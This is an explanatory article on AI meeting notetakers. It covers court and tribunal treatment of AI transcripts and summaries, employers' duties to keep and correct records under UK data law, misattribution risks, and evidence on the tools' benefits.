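Boorghani reports that nobody in the meeting had started the recording, and that logging in triggered it because of how someone had connected an account to a calendar. Judge Jennifer Thurston refused to consider the transcripts because "no party has made any effort to demonstrate its accuracy or trustworthiness." She did not find that they were wrong. She ordered G6, on other grounds, to pay $406,958 within 48 hours or explain why she shouldn't hold it in contempt.

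Her caution makes sense for anything that one side presents as an admission, because whether a statement is an admission depends on who said it. If one lawyer says, "So your position is that the money was never returned", and the software drops "So your position is that" and puts the rest under the other lawyer's name, the transcript will contain an admission that nobody made.

Exactly a year earlier, a judge in Los Angeles rejected a party's objection to the use of AI for transcripts (Kin, 2025, *Tentative Ruling*). The party argued that AI was changing quickly, might "hallucinate" and had no established role in preparing transcripts as evidence, but the court's rules let the other side prepare the record itself. The two rulings don't really conflict, because the party in Los Angeles objected to AI in general, while in *Camarillo* nobody had vouched for one particular transcript. An American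 court may well accept an AI transcript if somebody has checked it against the recording, but two rulings, one of them provisional, don't settle the matter.

### Grievances, disciplinary cases and British tribunals

In British employment tribunals, each side normally has to give the other all the relevant documents it holds. Lewis Silkin's *AI in the Employment Tribunal* (2025) explains that a document is anything that records information, which could include both what someone typed into an AI tool and its output. An employer would therefore find it hard to withhold a relevant AI summary of a grievance meeting, even if it regarded the summary as a rough draft. If the employer's final notes say an employee "offered" to change her hours and the AI draft says she "agreed", her lawyer and the employer's may prefer different versions.

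A false summary could also make a dismissal unfair. The law firm DAC Beachcroft warns that an employer risks this by relying on generative AI to assess whether someone is guilty of misconduct, because people have to make that decision. Employees must also know who is deciding, and tribunals are hearing more disputes about managers' use of AI, according to Howard Kennedy's *AI in employment procedures*. A manager who reads only the summary of an investigation meeting may believe that she has made her own decision. But if the summary changed "I might have sent it" to "He admitted sending it", her decision would rest on the software's error about the most important fact.

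Employees can't always demand the full transcript. In *J Alom v The Financial Conduct Authority* (Judge Auerbach, 2025), an employer had dismissed a man after finding that he had sent a colleague an anonymous email, which he denied. The employer had not given him the transcripts of its interview with the colleague. Mondaq's *EAT ruling highlights the risks in using a prepared script* explains that this did not make the dismissal unfair, because the charges relied only on two emails, he had received a report summarising the colleague's evidence, and the person who decided the case hadn't seen the transcripts either.

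That reasoning depends heavily on the facts. If an employee were dismissed because of a remark an AI summary attributed to him, the summary would be central to the case, and he would have a much better argument for seeing the transcript behind it. Under the code of practice from Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes, employees should already normally receive copies of written evidence.

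Disputes about meeting notes are much older than AI. In the Employment Tribunal case *Stuart Lambert v Roof Maker Ltd*, the employer audio-recorded a disciplinary meeting and then lost the recording. The employee had not signed the remaining notes and did not accept that they were accurate. The judgment's account of the meeting doesn't mention AI, but without a recording it is very difficult to prove who is right about notes, whether a person or a program wrote them.

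### Which record to rely on

The records of a meeting differ in what they can prove about who said what.

| Record | What it can settle | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The words people used and, usually, whose voice it was | It leaves out earlier emails and later changes of mind |
| AI transcript | The words, if the speech recognition was accurate | It may put the right words under the wrong name |
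| AI summary | Very little by itself | It may change the person, drop a condition or merge two remarks |
| Approved minutes | What the participants accepted as the record | People may approve them without reading closely |

Approved minutes have authority because the people at the meeting had a chance to object to them. Loughborough University in England records most of its human resources meetings, and an HR representative also takes brief notes or lists the key actions. Its *Note-taking guidelines* let those present comment on the notes before anyone treats them as a reasonable reflection of the meeting. An employer could handle an AI summary the same way, though a busy colleague's silence is weaker evidence that the summary is accurate than a reply confirming it.

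A British legal guide on Mondaq recommends that software automatically mark raw transcripts as "AI-generated, draft only". Readers who see this label know not to rely on the text yet, but the draft still falls under the broad definition of a document that tribunals use, so an inaccurate draft can still turn up in a dispute.

How long to keep the recording and transcript is harder to decide. Linklaters' *On the record* (2026) advises employers to keep transcripts for as short a time as possible, unless they have a duty to preserve them. In the United States, according to Legal 500, a company that is sued may have to save its AI transcripts and hand them over. Early deletion limits how much private conversation can leak or come out in a lawsuit, but it removes the evidence an employee would need to show that a summary misquoted them.

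Some organisations keep summaries instead of full transcripts, Stoller reports. That protects people from having every careless remark on file, but it leaves no transcript to correct the summary, which is the record more likely to misattribute what someone said. A better compromise would be to keep the recording for a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, so that the people named in the summary can object, and then delete it unless there is a dispute.

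### Correcting inaccurate personal data

A summary line such as "Tom will do the migration" is personal data under British law because it is about an identifiable person. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has consulted on how this requirement applies to the output of generative AI (Bird & Bird, *ICO’s third consultation on generative AI*).

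People can also ask for a correction, which the law calls *rectification*. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* discusses this right for AI training data and advises organisations to put more effort into checking data when its accuracy matters more. It seems sensible for employers to do the same with summaries, checking a line in someone's disciplinary file more carefully than a note about who would bring a projector to a meeting.

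People in the UK also have a right to complain directly to the organisation that controls their data. Bevan Brittan's *Data Matters April 2026* (2026) gives 19 June 2026 as the date this right took effect. Lena could use it if her employer ignored a request to correct the words "with Lena's agreement".

The right to rectification is easiest to use when the error is plain. If the recording shows that Ana cancelled the demo but the summary attributes this to Tom, there is little to dispute. If Priya took Tom's "could" as an offer but he says he was only being polite, a recording won't show which reading is right. The fairest correction then is to quote Tom's words and add his objection. During a dispute, the employer should keep the original summary and add a dated correction, because changing the original could look like tampering.

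### What people remember and whom they blame

It is uncertain whether a false AI summary changes what people remember about a meeting, or whom they blame when a task isn't done. Psychologists who study eyewitnesses have long known that misleading information received after an event can change what people report remembering. A summary that arrives a minute after a call could plausibly do the same, but an official-looking error about a colleague may not affect memory the way a misleading question about a car accident does.

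Boorghani reports less direct evidence from a randomised trial of Microsoft's Copilot with 7,137 workers at 66 companies. Workers who had the tool attended as many meetings as those without it, but they were more likely to join over five minutes late and to leave more than ten minutes early. When more people miss part of a meeting, fewer can check the summary of that part against their own memory.

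Boorghani also cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. The workers reported applying real scrutiny to AI output about 59% of the time, and tended to apply less when they had more confidence in the tool. A common reason for not checking was that the task seemed trivial, and one of the survey paper's examples was a summary of meeting minutes. These habits are self-reported, and the workers may have overstated how much they check.

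When colleagues disagree about what was said, a summary gives an advantage to whoever agrees with it. If Priya asks Tom about the migration and he denies promising it, he may sound like he is making an excuse, because the summary has a date and his name on it. Once colleagues know that notetakers make mistakes, Tom could also break a real promise and blame the software. Both problems are worse when nobody kept the recording.

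### Who is misattributed more often

Nobody seems to have counted misattributions in real workplaces by accent, gender or rank. Tests of separate steps in the process suggest that errors affect some people more than others. In one large comparison, voice matching was less accurate for accented English. In the recap study, wrong pronouns were more common with non-Western names, and a tool for correcting speaker labels often failed to recognise non-English names. Someone with an unfamiliar accent and name could therefore be more likely to suffer an error and less able to correct it.

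People who share a microphone are also at greater risk, as are colleagues like Ana, who are mentioned in a meeting they didn't attend. Junior staff may find it harder to object to a false line, especially if it suits their manager. This is only a plausible guess, but an employer could test it by checking whose corrections reach the final summary.

### Benefits, and errors in human notes

The tools save some people time. In the Copilot trial, regular users spent about 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a fall of 31%, and had nearly four more hours of uninterrupted work, according to Boorghani. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, and the paper had not been peer reviewed. Time in meetings didn't change significantly overall, but it rose by about 13% at six of the companies.

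Estimates of the time saved depend on how researchers measure it. Participants in a separate British government trial estimated that Copilot saved them 26 minutes a day. Boorghani contrasts this with about 12 minutes a week in the randomised trial, averaged over everyone offered the tool. If that average covered the same kind of time as the 3.6 hours, only about one person in 18 could have been a regular user. These two figures probably measure different things, so neither alone is a reliable measure of the time Copilot saves.

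Social workers report benefits beyond the hours saved. They told the Ada Lovelace Institute that transcription tools helped them build relationships with the people in their care and improved their work-life balance, Information for Practice reports. Parker argues that the tools could let social workers spend considerably more time with those people. The institute's research also found that councils' evaluation of the tools was "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*, so the evidence for these benefits is largely what staff say.

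Recording may also change who speaks. Stoller describes a study of recorded meetings in which individual staff talked nearly as much as managers, and women participated 9% more than men. Read AI, which sells a meeting assistant, ran the study with the organisational behaviour expert Rebecca Hinds. The figures don't show that recording caused these patterns, since companies that record meetings may differ in other ways.

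Human notes have flaws too. Staff at Airbnb wrote less truthful notes than the company's AI system did, and Copilot users scored higher for accuracy than their colleagues in the small test at the Department for Business and Trade. A person taking minutes also has less attention for the discussion and may describe a disagreement in her own side's favour, although she can hear when a speaker sounds annoyed.

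None of those comparisons measured promises and objections separately, so they can't show whether a colleague or an AI notetaker is better at recording who agreed to what. An employer could find out by having someone take minutes alongside the AI for a month, then checking both against the recordings.
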